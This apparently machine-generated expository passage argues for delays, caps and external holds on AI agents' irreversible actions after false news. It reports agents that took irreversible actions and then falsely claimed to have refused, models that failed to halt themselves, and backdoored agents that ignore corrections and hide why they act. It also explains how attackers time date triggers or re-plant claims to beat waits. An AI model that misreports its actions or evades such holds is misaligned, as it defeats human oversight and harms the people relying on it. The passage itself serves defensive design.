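Suppose an agent buys parts for a factory and reads that a supplier has gone bankrupt. Cancelling the contracts by mistake would cost $10,000, and each hour's delay costs $100 if the report is true. The report has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false and still uncorrected, it has a 50% chance of being corrected in the next hour, so each hour without a correction makes the report more likely to be true.

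| Hours without a correction | Chance that the report is false | Expected loss avoided by waiting another hour | Expected cost of waiting another hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | $1,000 | $80 |
| 1 | 11.1% | $556 | $89 |
| 2 | 5.9% | $294 | $94 |
| 3 | 3.0% | $152 | $97 |
| 4 | 1.5% | $77 | $98 |

The agent should wait four hours and then cancel. If the factory could reinstate the contracts for $500, waiting the first hour would avoid an expected loss of only $50, so the agent should cancel immediately. How long an agent waits should therefore depend on how easily someone can undo the action.

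If h is 1%, as it might be in a data void, waiting an hour avoids an expected loss of just $20, which is less than the wait costs, even though the report is as likely to be false as before. The formula only shows whether more time would help. If it wouldn't, the agent needs some other check before it acts.

Some developers already grade actions by reversibility. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that labels every action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling goes ahead immediately, uploading a file needs the user's approval, and a language model decides about uncertain cases such as clicking a button. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a system's state before any destructive action so that someone can restore the files, which makes L smaller. A saved state can't undo sent emails or requests to outside services, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for those.

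### The slowest copy

An hour's wait would have outlasted the false edit to Sam Altman's Wikipedia article, which stayed up for 42 minutes. Even a two-week wait could have been too short for the rabies hoax, which DuckDuckGo was still repeating 18 days after the date on the article it cited.

The wait also has to cover copies of the false report. Suppose that an agent saw Altman's date of death in Google's panel at 10:00 UTC and checked the panel again an hour later. Wikipedia's editors had removed the claim at 10:29, but the panel might still have shown it. An agent that can't tell which copy it will see next should allow for the slowest:

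minimum wait = time to correct the original + time for the slowest copy to catch up

In Altman's case, the extra wait could be from 42 minutes to about ten and a half hours, depending on when Google's panel changed. An agent that knows where the claim began can avoid most of this wait by checking there instead.

The waiting period can also start too early. The old article about United Airlines was on Google News for about 33 hours before it reached traders' terminals. A 24-hour wait that began when Google indexed the article would have ended before anyone had a reason to deny it. Ideally the wait would start when the claim reaches people who could correct it, but an agent can only guess when that happens.

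### Existing rules that impose a delay

Stock exchanges halt trading in a company's shares so that investors can absorb important news. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, says in its guide *Trading Halts, Delays and Suspensions* that these halts typically last less than an hour and that all other US markets must observe them. Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Issues New FAQ On MarketWatch News Submittals* (2024) gives 30 minutes as the usual maximum for a news halt on Nasdaq. The United halt lasted 83 minutes. During a halt, even people who urgently need money cannot sell their shares.

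Other halts depend only on prices. US exchanges normally stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The false tweet about explosions at the White House moved the market by only about 1%, and the false tariff headline moved it upwards, so neither would have triggered this rule. A halt triggered only by large reactions can miss a false report that does damage by causing a smaller one.

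Wikipedia delays publication instead. On the German edition, an edit by someone who hasn't logged in stays hidden from most readers until an established editor has checked it. German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* (2024) puts the median wait at about 29 minutes and the average at 26 hours and 42 minutes. The 5% of edits that wait more than three and a half days pull the average up. Corrections and other honest edits wait too. The English edition has a similar system called pending changes, but uses it only on selected articles. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, urged a broader version in 2009 after vandals falsely reported the deaths of two US senators.

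Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have to settle what happened before they pay out. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and puts down a bond, typically $750. Anyone then has two hours to dispute it by putting down the same amount. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the whole bond. The first dispute leads to a new proposal. A second leads to 24 to 48 hours of debate, then a vote that takes about another 48 hours. Winners usually wait two hours but may wait about four days.

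UMA, which runs the dispute system, reports that people disputed 1.67% of more than 22,000 outcomes, or about 370. This figure doesn't count any wrong outcomes that nobody disputed. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* discusses a baseball market that settled wrongly, and notes that the system assumes someone is available to challenge a bad proposal. A two-hour window gives little protection if nobody is watching, and the same is true of making an agent wait in a data void.

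The US military's two-sensor rule for missile warning sets no fixed waiting period. Before treating an attack as real, officers look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars detect the missiles some minutes later. Waiting for the radars uses up some of the time available to respond, since an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive. In November 1979, US warning computers displayed a large Soviet attack after a training scenario got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, and neither had detected any missiles. The calendar agent could similarly check a webcam pointed at the town hall clock, which planted articles can't affect.

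### Fixed waits, random waits and caps

A fixed wait makes every agent pause for the same time, while a random wait gives each agent a different delay. A cap limits how many agents may take the same drastic step in a given period. Suppose 270 ordinary agents read a false report at the same moment, and each abandons its planned action if it sees a correction. The table shows how many would act.

| Rule | Correction after 42 minutes | Correction after 3 hours | No correction |
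|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 270 at once | 270 at once | 270 at once |
| Fixed wait of one hour | 0 | 270 at once | 270 at once |
| Random wait of up to 24 hours | About 8 | About 34 | 270 over a day |
| Cap of ten an hour | 10 | 30 | 270 over about 27 hours |

The fixed wait either works completely or only postpones the problem by an hour. The random wait lets a few agents act early but prevents them from all acting together. Combining the two would be better. With a one-hour minimum and a random extra delay of up to 24 hours, no agent would act before the 42-minute correction, and 22 or 23 would act before the three-hour one. Spreading actions out has limits, though. In the stock market that Wang and Saxena simulated, giving agents different intervals usually prevented a crash with 400 agents, but not with 600.

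A backdoored agent is harder to stop, because its hidden rule may make it ignore the correction. In that case, it will still try to act when the wait ends, and a person or a separate program would have to cancel the action. The agent doesn't need to mention that a news report prompted the action, so the program may have no way to detect this. The program would therefore have to delay every deletion, whatever reason the agent gave.

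A wait helps against a backdoor mainly by giving people time to notice that something is wrong. If 270 agents ask to delete their backups within a minute of one another, the burst of requests is itself a warning. A random delay should start only after each request has entered the queue, because nobody would see the burst if the agents spread out their own requests.

A cap on how many actions an agent can take per hour limits the damage even if nobody notices the attack for a while. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends that a program outside the model limit the volume and rate of actions, and that storage systems refuse bulk deletions. But a cap ignores how important each action is, so an agent limited to ten actions could still delete a hospital's backups. An attacker could also use up the hourly allowance with trivial requests, which would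 block legitimate ones.

### Holds outside the model

Any of these rules can fail if the model has to enforce it on itself. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested six models on a task in which a tool's output contained an order to halt. All 120 runs stopped when the surrounding software enforced the halt, but only 28 of 120 did when the models had to stop themselves, and 20 of those 28 were runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The software stopped none of the 60 control runs, which contained no order to halt. However, it would not stop a hostile agent that can act outside the controlled software.

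The models in that test had no backdoors. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents, also without backdoors, that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused, and a backdoored agent could do this on purpose.

Written instructions can work well on an honest model. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. This resembles acting on false news, because in both cases a false statement leads to a destructive step. Without a safeguard, the over-correction rate was 41.9%. An instruction to find checkable evidence before undoing anything reduced it to 13.2%, and an external gate that withheld destructive commands reduced it to 11.9%. The gate's advantage should be much larger with a backdoored model, which might ignore the instruction.

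Several proposals from 2026 put such a hold outside the model:

- *Right to History* (2026) lets an operator list the kinds of action that need human approval. The agent can continue with other work while one of these waits. A rejected request still uses up 20% of the resources reserved for it, which might discourage an attacker from flooding the queue.
- *MemTX* (2026) blocks irreversible actions while the beliefs behind them are still tentative. In its example, an agent can't issue a refund until it has settled whether the customer is eligible. Reversible actions go ahead.
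- *Kairos* (2026) applies changes to a private copy of the files and holds outgoing requests. If the agent doesn't need a real reply, it gets a stand-in and carries on. The agent has no other route to the outside.
- *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) delays an agent's trades on a blockchain, a shared ledger that grows in blocks, by 64 blocks. In its example, the owner starts revoking the agent's permission five blocks after a suspicious $50,000 trade, and the revocation becomes final 20 blocks later, so the trade fails. Had the owner started at block 50, the revocation would have come too late.

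Only the blockchain proposal uses a fixed delay, and that delay is meant to outlast the network's processing time, not a false news story. The other three proposals hold an action until a person approves it or some condition is met.

Another option is to let the agent act but delay its payment. Fortune (2026) describes a system that keeps an agent's fee in escrow until someone has verified the work. This suits a slide deck or a report, but an agent that trades currencies has to receive the customer's money before anyone can verify the result. For such tasks, the system adds collateral and optional insurance, which compensate the customer for a bad trade but don't prevent it.

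### Emergencies, patient attackers and dates

The most obvious objection is that some news requires immediate action. If hackers are inside a company's network, an hour's wait could be disastrous. The formula allows for this, since a large c makes the wait short or zero. But exempting every report that sounds urgent would help attackers, who would write urgent reports. It is safer to exempt actions that someone can undo. For example, an agent could disconnect a server at once but wait before erasing it. This doesn't help when the urgent action is irreversible, such as selling shares on bad news.

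Patient attackers can choose a subject whose errors nobody is likely to correct. They can also put a false claim back after someone removes it, as vandals did with Altman's article about two hours after the first correction. An agent that checked again at that moment would have found the claim there, as if it had never been removed. But patience helps the attacker much less when the claim is about a famous event, because a longer wait gives more people time to publish a denial.

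A wait does even less against a date trigger, because there is no false report to correct. If every agent waits 24 hours, a builder who knows this can set the trigger one day earlier. Human review and caps can still help. In the earlier invented example, a date trigger made about 19,900 agents act on the same day. If a single cap let only ten agents act each hour, they would need 83 days. But separate companies have no shared counter to enforce a single cap. If the agents were spread evenly across 2,000 companies, each with its own cap of ten an hour, all of them could act within the first hour.
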